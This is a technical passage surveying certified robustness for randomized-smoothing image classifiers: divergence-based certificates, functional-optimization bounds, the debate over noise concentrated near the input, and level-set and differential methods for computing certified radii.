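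H_t is also the largest value of P(U) − tQ(U) over all regions U. Lecuyer and colleagues' privacy condition, P ≤ e^β P′ + γ for every outcome, is therefore the same as H_t ≤ γ at t = e^β.

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the hockey-stick divergences together recover the Neyman–Pearson certificate. The reason is short when there is one shift v and one rival. Write q_v for the shifted noise, and let U be an error region with original probability 1 − ρ. Since H_t is the largest value of q_v(U) − t·q(U), the error after the shift satisfies

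q_v(U) ≤ t(1 − ρ) + H_t(q_v‖q)

for every t. The bound is exact when U is the Neyman–Pearson region with threshold t, because this region contains precisely the points where q_v exceeds tq. So the smallest bound over all t equals the growth function, and the best t is the likelihood ratio at the boundary of the worst error region. In the four-cell example this is 1.5, the ratio in cell C, where the budget for errors runs out at the break-even point.

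For Gaussian noise, with r = ‖v‖₂/σ, the integral has a closed form:

H_t = Φ( r/2 − (log t)/r ) − t Φ( −r/2 − (log t)/r ).

At ρ = 0.9 and r = 1.28, the best t is about 2.27, and H_t is 0.273. The bound on the error is 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.273 = 0.5, so it reaches a tie at exactly the Neyman–Pearson radius. With t = 1, the bound reaches 0.5 at 1.05σ, which is the total-variation radius in the table.

A two-class certificate needs only one value of t. With separate bounds p_A and p_B, the theorem uses two, one to limit how far the top class's probability can fall and the other to limit how far the competing class's probability can rise. Choosing these values well requires knowing how the divergence depends on t, with a bound that holds for every allowed attack. This is simple under Gaussian noise because the longest attack is the worst for every t. Rose and Oprea show that a single worst shift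 also exists for uniform noise against every ℓp adversary and for Laplace noise against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ adversaries, but Laplace noise against an ℓ2 adversary needs special treatment.

Dvijotham and colleagues used hockey-stick divergences only for Gaussian noise because these divergences are harder to estimate for other noises. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. If the noise is independent in each dimension, the Rényi divergence of the whole vector is the sum of the divergences for each dimension, but hockey-stick divergences do not add up this way. For Laplace noise, Rose and Oprea instead integrate numerically over the distribution of the combined likelihood ratio.

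### Using more than the class probabilities

Dvijotham and colleagues called a certificate information-limited if the only information it uses about the base classifier is p_A and p_B. They also derived a full-information certificate, which can use the whole distribution of the base classifier's scores under the original noise.

Many classifiers return a score for each class, and a smoothed classifier can average these scores over the noise instead of counting votes. Suppose a classifier gives "ship" 0.9 and "airplane" 0.1 on every noisy copy of a photograph. If we know only the averages, we must allow for a classifier that is certain of "ship" on 90% of the copies and certain of "airplane" on the rest, so the certified radius under Gaussian noise is 1.28σ. If we also know that the scores never vary, no attack can change the average, because any set of images with zero probability under the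 original Gaussian noise still has zero probability when the noise is shifted.

The general method works with the score gap s, the winner's score minus the rival's, and asks whether its average can become negative under any distribution within the divergence bounds. Choose a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each function h_i and a number b, and let h_λ be the weighted sum of the h_i. Its convex conjugate is h_λ*(y), the largest value of uy − h_λ(u) over u ≥ 0. After any permitted change in the noise, the average gap is at least

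b − Σ λ_i τ_i − E[ h_λ*( b − s(x + δ) ) ],

where δ comes from the original noise. To see this, let u be the likelihood ratio between the new noise and the old. By the definition of the conjugate, u(b − s) is at most h_λ(u) + h_λ*(b − s). Averaging both sides over the original noise gives the bound, since the average of u is 1, the average of us is the gap under the new noise, and the average of h_λ(u) is at most Σ λ_i τ_i.

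Any λ and b that make the expression nonnegative therefore give a certificate, and a convex solver searches for the best pair. The expression no longer depends on the noise distribution around the attacked input, so samples around the original input are enough to estimate the expectation.

If the base classifier only casts votes, s can only be 1, 0 or −1, and its distribution consists of the same three probabilities as θ. Full information then gives no advantage for a given set of divergences. It can help when the classifier outputs graded scores, but according to Yang and colleagues, the full-information algorithm takes 100 times as long to run as methods that use only ρ.

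In tests on several image tasks and one audio task, Dvijotham and colleagues improved on earlier methods in either computation time or certified robustness, for several types of attack.

### Noises other than the Gaussian

The framework accepts any noise in principle, but the right divergence depends on the noise. Under uniform noise, KL divergence gives no certificate. Any attack, however small, shifts the cube of noise onto points that had zero probability under the original noise. The likelihood ratio is infinite at those points, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Total variation gives the tight radius because the ratio is 1 wherever the original and shifted cubes overlap.

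For Laplace noise with scale λ and an ℓ1 adversary, the infinite-order Rényi divergence gives the tight radius, which is 1.61λ at ρ = 0.9. If the attack changes a single input number by kλ, the KL divergence is k + e^(−k) − 1, which gives a radius of only 1.21λ at the same ρ.

Hayes applied the KL method to a family of noises whose density is proportional to exp(−|z/λ|^p) in each input coordinate, and paired each noise with the ℓp adversary of the same p. For p = 1, which is Laplace noise, Hayes replaced the exact KL divergence with the simpler upper bound ‖v‖₁/λ, which reduces the radius at ρ = 0.9 to 0.51λ. In tests on 400 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ℓ1 certificates were weaker than both the privacy bound and Li and colleagues' bound. The ℓ2 certificates beat the privacy bound and roughly matched Li and colleagues'.

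For larger p, the KL divergence also includes lower-power terms. With p = 4, it depends on both the attack's ℓ4 norm and its Euclidean length, so an ℓ4 certificate must also limit the Euclidean length.

Yang and colleagues objected that the f-divergence framework's information-limited radii are, in practice, too loose for noises other than the Gaussian. As evidence, they reported that networks trained the same way with Laplace noise achieved better certified results with the exact Laplace formula. The framework itself does not have to be loose in this case, because the infinite-order Rényi divergence is tight for Laplace noise against an ℓ1 adversary. The looseness probably came from the divergences that Dvijotham and colleagues used.

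The other objection is that the first step requires deriving the divergence bounds by hand for every combination of noise, divergence and norm, although the programme in the second step is easy to solve. According to Yang and colleagues, Dvijotham and colleagues could derive these bounds for noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖_p) against an adversary with the same ℓp norm, but not against one with a different norm. Their method therefore did not cover Laplace noise against an ℓ∞ adversary.

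Later work has supplied some of the missing bounds. Rose and Oprea derive Rényi and hockey-stick formulas for Gaussian, Laplace, uniform and random-flip noise, and combine them to certify models against poisoned training data. But as of 2026, finding the worst shift under uniform noise is still difficult for some norms, and they use a loose bound there. *CRFL* (2021) uses the f-divergence approach, with the KL divergence, to certify models whose parameters, rather than inputs, have been randomly perturbed.

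## Certification as functional optimization, and noise concentrated near the input, 2019–2020

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, treated certification as a search over every function that could be the base classifier. The exact solution gives the same radii as the Neyman–Pearson lemma and the hockey-stick divergences. The formulation also splits the certificate into an accuracy term and a robustness term, which they used to argue for noise that lies closer to the input than Gaussian noise does. They reported gains of a few percentage points, but Yang and colleagues, who studied similar noise at the same time, found no advantage.

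### The worst function

Let f(x + z) be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the base classifier returns the winning class on the noisy image x + z. For a deterministic classifier it is always 0 or 1. The average of f under the original noise q is ρ. After an attack v, the noise has the shifted distribution q_v, and the winning class's share of the vote is the average of f under q_v. The lowest possible share is the solution of

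minimize E_{q_v}[ f(x + z) ] over all v in B and all f with values in [0, 1]

subject to E_q[ f(x + z) ] = ρ.

If the minimum is above 1/2, the answer is certified, because the real network is one of the functions in the search. A smaller set of functions would give a better bound, and a set containing only the network would give an exact one, but finding the worst attack would then be intractable. Zhang and colleagues used all functions with values in [0, 1], which makes the problem solvable without knowledge of the network.

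The solution takes two steps. For any number t ≥ 0, the constraint allows us to write the vote after the attack as

∫ f q_v = tρ − ∫ f (tq − q_v).

The last integral is largest when f is 1 wherever tq exceeds q_v and 0 everywhere else. Therefore

vote after v ≥ tρ − ∫ max(tq − q_v, 0).

Every t gives a valid lower bound, and maximizing over t gives the highest one. This maximization is the dual problem, and t is a Lagrange multiplier.

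In the four-cell example from the section on the Neyman–Pearson certificate, with ρ = 0.8, the bound is 0.40 at t = 1, 0.45 at t = 1.5 and 0.40 at t = 2. The best value, 0.45, equals one minus the worst error of 0.55 from the knapsack argument.

### Three routes to one radius

The integral in the bound is a hockey-stick divergence in another form:

∫ max(tq − q_v, 0) = t − 1 + H_t(q_v‖q).

Substituting this turns the lower bound on the vote into 1 − [ t(1 − ρ) + H_t(q_v‖q) ]. The bracketed expression is the f-divergence framework's hockey-stick bound on the error, and its minimum over t is the growth function. The worst function f is 0 on the Neyman–Pearson error region, where the likelihood ratio is at least t.

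For a given shift, the three frameworks give the same number when each is solved exactly. Their radii differ only if someone uses a looser divergence or a poor value of t.

The choice between them is then a matter of convenience. Rose and Oprea use noise that combines random subsampling of the training data with changes to features and labels. They chose the divergence form, which lets them bound each random step separately and combine the results, whereas the Neyman–Pearson approach requires a new derivation for every combination.

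A certificate must also cover all the attacks in B. The dual problem uses the same t for all of them, so its bound could be below the true minimum. Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound equals the true minimum if a single shift is the worst for every t. This condition, which they call strong duality, holds for Gaussian noise against an ℓ2 adversary and for Laplace noise against an ℓ1 adversary.

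For Gaussian noise and an attack of length r, the best t is exp( rΦ⁻¹(ρ)/σ − r²/(2σ²) ), and the bound reaches 1/2 at the known radius σΦ⁻¹(ρ). For Laplace noise, the dual also gives the known ℓ1 radius. Applying the dual separately to the winner and the runner-up gives Cohen and colleagues' formula with two probabilities. Zhang and colleagues left this version out of their experiments because the methods they compared against used only ρ.

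### The thin shell

Over a whole set of attacks, the certificate is the largest value over t of

tρ − max over v in B of ∫ max(tq − q_v, 0).

Zhang and colleagues call the first term accuracy, and it depends on how often the network recognises the noisy images. They call the second term robustness, and it depends only on the noise and the allowed attacks. They concluded that good noise should be concentrated near zero, so that the images stay recognisable, and have long tails, so that the original and shifted noise overlap.

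Gaussian noise in high dimension is not close to zero. Its density is highest at zero, but the amount of space at distance r grows as r^(d−1), so the length of a noise vector has density proportional to

r^(d−1) exp( −r²/(2σ²) ).

For large d, the length of Gaussian noise has a narrow peak near σ√d. With σ = 0.5, the typical length is 27.7 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of only 0.35 on both. Almost all the noise therefore lies in a thin shell around the input. Laplace noise behaves similarly in the ℓ1 norm.

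To cancel part of the factor r^(d−1), Zhang and colleagues proposed the density

q(z) ∝ ‖z‖₂^(−k) exp( −‖z‖₂²/(2s²) ),

with an analogous version of Laplace noise that uses the ℓ1 norm in both factors. The density is infinite at zero for any k above 0. The length now has a density proportional to r^(d−k−1) exp(−r²/(2s²)), exactly like that of Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in d − k dimensions.

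The new parameter k appears to offer a better trade-off than shrinking the noise. In 100 dimensions with s = 1, raising k from 0 to 75 halves the noise's typical length from 10 to 5 but leaves the standard deviation of the length at about 0.7. Halving σ in ordinary Gaussian noise halves both. Zhang and colleagues took the wider spread in length as a sign of greater robustness.

### Computing the certificate

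The new densities have no closed-form radius, so Zhang and colleagues computed the bound numerically, which requires knowing the worst shift. They proved that, for every t, the worst shift for the ℓ1 version of the noise against an ℓ1 adversary with budget r puts the whole budget on one input coordinate. For the ℓ2 version against an ℓ2 adversary, the direction makes no difference and the worst shift is the longest one allowed.

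Part of the proof shows that enlarging any component of the attack never reduces the discrepancy between the original and shifted noise distributions. It pairs each point beyond the centre of the shifted noise with its mirror image on the near side. The shifted noise has the same density at both points, but the original noise has at least as high a density at the mirror image, because that point is closer to the original input.

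With the shift v fixed, one draws N samples z_1, …, z_N from q and averages max( t − q_v(z_i)/q(z_i), 0 ). Each term lies between 0 and t, so a standard inequality puts the true integral within

t √( log(2/η) / (2N) )

of the average, with probability at least 1 − η. These samples require no runs of the network, only evaluations of the density. The value of t comes from a grid search on a small first sample, and fresh samples then give the final bound.

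Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, which gives a margin of about 0.006t. Under Gaussian noise at ρ = 0.9, where the best t is 2.27, subtracting this margin would reduce the radius by about 3%, a small disadvantage for the numerical method compared with the closed formula.

### Noise for an ℓ∞ adversary

The ℓ∞ radius of Gaussian noise is its ℓ2 radius divided by √d, and Zhang and colleagues showed that the same holds for noise with the extra factor ‖z‖₂^(−k). Against an ℓ∞ adversary, they therefore proposed a mixed density:

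q(z) ∝ ‖z‖∞^(−k) exp( −‖z‖₂²/(2s²) ).

Among noise vectors of the same Euclidean length, the first factor gives more weight to those whose entries are similar in size. These vectors point towards the corners of a cube, as does the worst attack, which changes every input number by r. Placing more noise in these directions was meant to increase the overlap between the original and shifted distributions.

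They also considered using the ℓ∞ norm in both factors, but proved that this fails in high dimension. If the noise is small enough to leave images recognisable, the discrepancy approaches its largest possible value, and nothing can be certified unless ρ is very close to 1. In a five-dimensional test, the mixed density gave the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness, while the pure ℓ∞ version did worse than noise based on the ℓ2 norm.

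### Reported gains

Zhang and colleagues used only networks that other researchers had trained on standard noise, mostly Gaussian or Laplace, and changed only the noise and the calculation used for certification. The entries below give certified accuracies in percent, first with the standard noise (Laplace for ℓ1, Gaussian for ℓ2) and then with the new noise. Each accuracy is the best result over the available networks.

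| Dataset and adversary | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 49 → 51 | 30 → 34 | 19 → 22 | 14 → 17 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 43 → 46 | 23 → 25 | 14 → 16 | 10 → 11 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 50 → 51 | 41 → 42 | 33 → 36 | 29 → 30 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 49 → 50 | 37 → 39 | 29 → 31 | 19 → 21 |

The new noise gave higher certified accuracy at every reported radius, by one to four points. The ℓ2 tests used k = 500 on CIFAR-10 and k = 50,000 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, k = 100 gave almost no gain. At k = 2,000, certified accuracy fell from 60% to 56% at radius 0.25 but rose from 12% to 15% at radius 1.75.

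The ℓ∞ gains over Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 were larger:

| ℓ∞ radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 58 | 42 | 31 | 25 | 18 | 13 |
| Mixed-norm noise | 60 | 47 | 38 | 32 | 23 | 17 |

Both types of noise gave only trivial ℓ∞ results on ImageNet, which is consistent with the limits on high-dimensional ℓ∞ certification that other researchers proved the same year.

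In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020), one reviewer doubted that gains of about one point were significant, and another objected that the Gaussian baseline was weak for ℓ∞. Interval bound propagation, which traces the range of possible values through the network, had already certified about 32% at 8/255, the same as the mixed-norm noise. A smoothed classifier from other work had reached about 63% at 2/255, compared with 60% in this paper.

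### The reply from Yang and colleagues

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang and colleagues tested the idea, which they called the "soap-bubble hypothesis" after the title of an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper. They calculated certified radii for noise distributions in 3,072 dimensions at equal σ and found that an infinite density at the origin only reduces the radius for a given ρ.

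The size of the reduction depends on the exponent. One of their examples is noise with density proportional to ‖z‖∞^(−j) exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), against an ℓ1 adversary. The radii are almost the same as without the factor ‖z‖∞^(−j) when j = 2,972, but much smaller when j = 3,070. At the lower exponent, the noise still lies in a fairly thin shell, with a spread of about 10% in its ℓ∞ norm, compared with about 71% at the higher exponent. Yang and colleagues concluded that noise does better when it is concentrated near one level set, and that the shape of the level set matters most.

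They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noise from the ℓ2 family. After they tuned the exponent, certified accuracy only matched that of Gaussian noise. In a third test, they trained networks on one noise and classified images under another, all at σ = 0.5. Each network was most accurate under the noise it had been trained on, even though some of the alternatives put more probability near zero.

### Whether the findings conflict

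Yang and colleagues compared radii at a fixed ρ, and separately compared networks trained on each noise. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the certified accuracy of networks trained on standard noise. Certified accuracy depends on both the radius formula and the ρ each network reaches, so a noise with slightly smaller radii at the same ρ could still give higher certified accuracy if it raised ρ enough.

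However, the noise in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was no closer to the input than the Gaussian noise. They chose s to keep the typical length the same, which also makes σ practically equal. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and k = 500, the typical length is 27.7 under both noises, and the standard deviation of the length rises only from 0.35 to 0.39, so their noise formed a slightly thicker shell around the input.

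A thicker shell cannot noticeably increase the ℓ2 radius at a given ρ, although Zhang and colleagues had taken the spread in the length of the noise as a sign of robustness. As in the Gaussian case, the limit comes from a linear base classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack, because no valid certificate can exceed the distance to that boundary. For a given ρ, this distance depends only on how the noise is distributed in the direction of the attack. In that direction, the new noise with k = 500 is almost exactly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the limit is within a small fraction of a percent of the Gaussian radius, σΦ⁻¹(ρ).

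The same reasoning applies to the mixed-norm noise and an ℓ∞ adversary, with a boundary perpendicular to the attack that raises every input number equally. Flipping the sign of any coordinate leaves the noise distribution unchanged, so the noise component along the attack direction again has standard deviation σ. This component is a sum of 3,072 terms with random signs, which makes it nearly Gaussian. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore at most about σΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d, the value for Gaussian noise.

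Any real gain must then come from a higher ρ, but the ℓ2 noise with k = 500 can raise it only slightly. This noise differs from the Gaussian only in the distribution of its length, and the total variation distance between the two is about 0.04, so ρ can differ by at most about four percentage points for any network. To gain that much, a network would have to respond to differences of around 1% in the length of the noise. Yang and colleagues' test with mismatched noises is also evidence against a higher ρ, although it used different networks and measured ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues published certified accuracies but not the values of ρ under each noise, so the source of their gains is unclear.

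Yang and colleagues' findings on the radius at a given ρ agree with this calculation, and the case for preferring norm-power noise to Gaussian noise is weak when ρ is the only measurement. The same family has proved more useful with a second measurement. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measured how often the base classifier is right when the noise is restricted to a smaller ball. They chose an exponent within 30 of d, far larger relative to d than in the 2020 experiments, and proved that the ℓ2 radius can then grow in proportion to √d, provided that the base classifier makes no errors inside a suitable ball around the input. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends this work to a version of the noise with an additional adjustable exponent.

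## Computing radii from level sets and from infinitesimal shifts, 2020

Yang and colleagues proposed two ways to calculate radii when the worst error region has a curved boundary, as it does for most noises other than the Gaussian. The level-set method cuts the error region into thin slices and adds up their probabilities, which gives the exact radius if the noise is symmetric enough. The differential method bounds how fast errors can grow under a tiny attack, then adds up many such steps to get a radius. It works for many more noises and often gives a one-line formula, but the radius can be smaller than the exact one.

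### Slicing the error region

The superlevel set U_a is the region where the noise density is at least a. Its boundary is the level set, where the density equals a. The level sets of Gaussian noise are spheres.

The worst error region S for an attack v contains the points z where q(z − v) is at least t times q(z). Consider only the points with original density a. Such a point belongs to S if its shifted density is at least ta, which means that it lies in U_ta after that set has moved by v. Each slice of S is therefore the part of one level set that lies inside one shifted superlevel set. Adding up the slices gives

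q(S) = ∫ ∫ a / ‖∇q(z)‖₂ dz da,

where the inner integral runs over the slice and the outer one over all a > 0. The gradient is in the denominator because neighbouring level sets lie closer together where the density is steep, so a slice there is thinner.

Slicing the same region into level sets of the shifted density gives the probability of S after the attack. A point with shifted density a belongs to S if its original density is at most a/t.

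These formulas hold for any noise with a differentiable density, but they help only if the slices have simple shapes. If the density depends only on Euclidean length, every level set is a sphere and every superlevel set is a ball, so a slice is a spherical cap. The share of a sphere of radius r that lies outside a ball of radius s, with centres a distance ε apart, is

W(r, s, ε) = B( ((r + ε)² − s²) / (4εr) ),

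where B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. Standard statistical software computes it quickly. What remains is to average this share over the length of the noise, which is a one-dimensional integral whatever the size of the image.

For Gaussian noise, the caps on all the spheres end at the same plane and form a half-space, but for other spherical noises they end at different distances. In one example, the noise is three-dimensional with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), the attack has length 2.27λ and the threshold t is about 2.7. The error region then contains no points within 1.6λ of the input. It covers 5% of the sphere of radius 2λ around the input, 13% at 3λ and 19% at 5λ, averaging 10% over the noise. Around the attacked input, the same region covers 51%, 43% and 37% of the spheres with these radii, averaging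 50%. So with ρ = 0.9, the shortest attack that can force a tie has length 2.27λ.

### A table of radii

This calculation starts from an attack and ends with a value of ρ, whereas certification starts from a measured ρ. Yang and colleagues therefore work through a list of radii in advance:

1. Choose radii r₁ < r₂ < … < r_N and a fixed direction, such as the first coordinate axis.
2. For each radius r_i, search for the threshold t at which the error region has probability 1/2 after an attack of that length.
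3. Calculate the region's original probability, p_i, and store it next to r_i.

Each p_i is the largest error probability at which the smoothed classifier still withstands every attack shorter than r_i. To certify an input, one looks up the largest r_i whose p_i is at least 1 − ρ.

For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, a coarse table with radii 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 would contain the error probabilities 0.309, 0.159, 0.067 and 0.023. An input with ρ = 0.9 has an error probability of 0.1, so the table certifies a radius of 1.0, although the exact radius is 1.28. A finer list of radii removes nearly all of this loss. Yang and colleagues published their code with stored tables, so certifying an image requires no integration after the network's votes are counted.

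The result is as tight as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, apart from rounding to the table. The method needs level sets whose overlaps are easy to calculate, such as concentric balls or cubes. The fixed direction in the first step must also be the worst one. This is certain when the noise is spherical and the adversary is ℓ2, because all directions are then equivalent.

### A speed limit for errors

The differential method extends Salman and colleagues' argument about the slope of the Gaussian vote to other noises. It asks how fast the error probability can rise when the input starts to move. For an error region of probability p, the fastest possible growth per unit of attack is

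Φ_q(p) = sup over ‖v‖ = 1 and q(U) = p of lim_{r→0} ( q(U − rv) − p ) / r,

where r approaches zero from above and the norm is that of the adversary. The subscript distinguishes Φ_q from the normal distribution function Φ.

Now move the input along a straight line towards the attacked image, and let p(s) be the error probability after a distance s. At every point on the way, the errors form some region with probability p(s) under the noise centred there. Their growth therefore cannot exceed the limit for that probability:

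dp/ds ≤ Φ_q(p(s)).

Raising the error probability by a small amount dp thus takes a distance of at least dp/Φ_q(p). The smoothed classifier can change its answer only once the error probability has climbed from 1 − ρ to 1/2, so it is safe within the radius

R = ∫ dp / Φ_q(p), with p running from 1 − ρ to 1/2.

This is like finding the minimum time for a journey on a road where the speed limit varies.

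To calculate Φ_q, write the density as proportional to exp(−ψ(z)). Moving the input in direction v makes the probability of an error region U grow at the rate

∫ ⟨v, ∇ψ(z)⟩ q(z) dz, taken over U.

Each point's contribution is proportional to its original probability times the slope of ψ in the direction of the attack. This is the knapsack problem again, with the slope in place of the likelihood ratio. The worst region consists of the points with the largest slope, added until their total original probability reaches p.

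The search over directions also becomes easier, because the growth rate is linear in v and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed attacks. For an ℓ1 adversary, the attacks at the corners spend the whole budget on one input number. For an ℓ∞ adversary, they change every number by the full amount, up or down. By symmetry, calculating the rate at one corner is usually enough.

For Laplace noise against an ℓ1 adversary, the slope of the log density along a coordinate is 1/λ on one half of the space and −1/λ on the other, so Φ_q(p) = p/λ for p up to 1/2. Integrating λ/p from 1 − ρ to 1/2 gives the known radius, λ log(1/(2(1 − ρ))).

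### Noise that depends on the largest coordinate

A less familiar example is the density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), whose level sets are cubes, against an ℓ1 adversary. At a typical point, only the coordinate with the largest absolute value affects the density. Suppose the attack raises the first input number. The slope of ψ then takes three values:

| Where the noise lands | Slope | Probability |
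|---|---|---|
| First coordinate is the largest in size, and positive | 1/λ | 1/(2d) |
| First coordinate is the largest in size, and negative | −1/λ | 1/(2d) |
| Another coordinate is the largest in size | 0 | 1 − 1/d |

The worst error region first takes all the points with slope 1/λ. That uses only 1/(2d) of the budget, and the rest goes to points with slope zero, which add nothing to the growth. So

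Φ_q(p) = 1/(2dλ) for every p between 1/(2d) and 1/2.

With a constant speed limit, the integral is just the distance from 1 − ρ to 1/2 divided by that limit:

R = 2dλ(ρ − 1/2).

The formula holds for ρ up to 1 − 1/(2d), which is 0.9998 on CIFAR-10. Above this value, the error budget is too small to include all the points with slope 1/λ, and the radius becomes λ(d − 1) + λ log(1/(2d(1 − ρ))). This radius grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, but very slowly. When all 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image receive the same class, it is only about 0.01% larger than the first formula would give.

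The factor d in the radius gives no advantage for high-resolution images when the noise size σ is fixed, because λ must then shrink almost in proportion to 1/d. The resulting radius is very close to 2√3 σ(ρ − 1/2), which is the exact radius for uniform noise on a cube.

The uniform density is constant inside the cube and drops to zero at its faces, so it has no slope to integrate. Yang and colleagues extended the method to densities with such jumps. When the cube moves along one axis, errors grow fastest if the base classifier is wrong in the thin layer that the cube newly covers. Errors there do not lower ρ, because the layer lies outside the original cube. This gives Φ_q(p) = 1/(2λ) for every p. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) states the same fact as a Lipschitz bound, in which the smoothed vote changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of ℓ1 distance.

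### A tight ℓ1 radius for independent noise

Gaussian, Laplace and uniform cube noise all add an independent random value to each input number. In all three cases, the logarithm of that value's density is a concave function, and the density is symmetric around zero. For any noise with these properties, Yang and colleagues proved that the ℓ1 radius is

R = F⁻¹(ρ),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of a single coordinate of the noise. So the radius is the value that one coordinate stays below with probability ρ, and the number of dimensions plays no role.

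The proof needs only one coordinate. By concavity, the slope of ψ along that coordinate never falls as the coordinate increases, so the worst error region is the set of points where the coordinate exceeds some value c. Integrating the slope over this region gives the density of the coordinate at c. As c moves by dc, the error probability p changes by this density times dc. The density cancels in dp/Φ_q(p), leaving dc, and the integral is the distance from the median, zero, to F⁻¹(ρ).

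As with the Gaussian radius, tightness follows because a base classifier can err on exactly the half-space in the proof.

### Radii at equal noise size

The table below compares radii for noise with σ = 1 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. This σ gives a scale λ of 0.71 for Laplace noise and 1.73 for the uniform cube. Formulas marked ≈ are approximations for high dimension.

| Noise | Adversary | Certified radius | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
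|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ℓ1 or ℓ2 | σΦ⁻¹(ρ) | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace | ℓ1 | λ log(1/(2(1 − ρ))) | 1.14 | 2.77 |
| Uniform on a cube | ℓ1 | 2λ(ρ − 1/2) | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Uniform on a ball | ℓ1 or ℓ2 | ≈ 2σΦ⁻¹(1/4 + ρ/2) | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Gaussian | ℓ∞ | σΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Laplace | ℓ∞ | ≈ λΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Uniform on a cube | ℓ∞ | 2λ(1 − (3/2 − ρ)^(1/d)) | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |

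Against an ℓ1 adversary, the uniform cube has the largest radius of the first three noises when ρ is below about 0.93, and Laplace noise has the largest when ρ is above about 0.95. In between, the Gaussian is slightly ahead. The cube's lead is greatest when ρ is barely above 1/2, where its radius is 38% larger than the Gaussian's and about two and a half times that of Laplace noise.

For inputs that the base classifier recognises almost every time, the order reverses, because the cube's radius reaches at most λ, or √3 σ ≈ 1.73σ, at ρ = 1. Lee and colleagues observed that this ceiling comes from the noise's bounded support. An attack that changes one number in the input by λ moves half of the cube outside the original cube.

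Gaussian and Laplace noise have no such edge, and the number of samples limits their certified radius. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the certified ℓ1 radius is 3.8σ with Gaussian noise and 6.3σ with Laplace noise. Cube-shaped noise therefore needs a larger σ to certify large radii. Yang and colleagues trained networks with σ up to 3.5 for cube-shaped noise, but only up to 1.5 for the other noises.

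A hard edge also hurts noise that is uniform on a ball. In high dimension, this noise and Gaussian noise both lie in thin shells of the same radius, but the uniform noise gives a certified ℓ2 radius about a fifth smaller at ρ = 0.9. This is because even a short attack moves much of the ball's outer layer beyond the original edge.

The choice of adversary matters more than any of these differences. The uniform cube has a larger radius than the Gaussian against an ℓ1 adversary at ρ = 0.9, but its ℓ∞ radius is only a fortieth of the Gaussian's, because an ℓ∞ attack shrinks the overlap between the original and shifted cubes along all 3,072 axes at once.

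### Where the differential method loses accuracy

At each step, the differential method assumes the error region where errors grow fastest, and that region may change as the input moves. A real base classifier has only one error region, so the certified radius can be smaller than necessary. With Gaussian noise the radius is tight, because the same half-space is the worst case at every step.

Under noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), the region whose probability grows fastest under an infinitesimal shift is a cone with its tip at the current input. No fixed region can be such a cone at every point on the attack's path, so the infinitesimal-shift method gives a smaller radius than the exact level-set calculation. In three dimensions, the maximum growth rate is Φ_q(p) = p(1 − p)/λ, which gives a radius of λ log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.9 this is 2.20λ, about 3% below the exact 2.27λ.

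Yang and colleagues compared the two methods for this noise in 2, 4, 32 and 1,024 dimensions, scaling λ to keep the size of each coordinate roughly constant. The differential radius was very slightly too small in 2 and 4 dimensions, but they could not distinguish the two curves in 32 and 1,024 dimensions. This is probably because high-dimensional noise lies in a thin shell, which the boundary of a cone cuts in a nearly flat circle. The cone then contains almost the same noise as a half-space, and the half-space can stay fixed during the attack.

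For some noise, the gap remains even in high dimension. One example is independent heavy-tailed noise, where each coordinate has a density proportional to (1 + |z_i|/σ)⁻⁴. The slope of ψ is steepest next to zero, so the fastest-growing region is a slab that begins at the current input. At ρ = 0.9, the differential method certifies an ℓ1 radius of 0.45σ. The exact calculation for an attack on a single coordinate gives 0.60σ, so the true ℓ1 radius lies between the two. Both figures are the same in any number of dimensions, because only one coordinate matters. The loss matters little in practice, since even 0.60σ is less than half the Gaussian radius.

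### Which noises and norms the methods cover

Between them, the two methods cover most combinations that researchers had considered by 2020, and many new ones:

| Noise | Adversaries | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials and power laws of ‖z‖₂ | ℓ2 | Level sets; also differential for exp(−‖z‖₂/λ) |
| Exponentials and power laws of ‖z‖∞ | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | Differential |
| Exponentials of ‖z‖₁, including Laplace | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | Differential |
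| Independent noise, log-concave or heavy-tailed | ℓ1 | Differential |

For noise with spherical level sets, an ℓ2 radius of R also gives an ℓ1 radius of R and an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, as it does for the Gaussian. The differential method also covers Laplace noise against an ℓ∞ adversary, one of the pairs that the f-divergence framework had left out. When an attack raises every input value equally, the slope of ψ is the number of positive noise values minus the number of negative ones, divided by λ. This difference is distributed like heads minus tails in a series of fair coin tosses, which is close to a normal distribution for thousands of pixels, so the formula contains Φ⁻¹.

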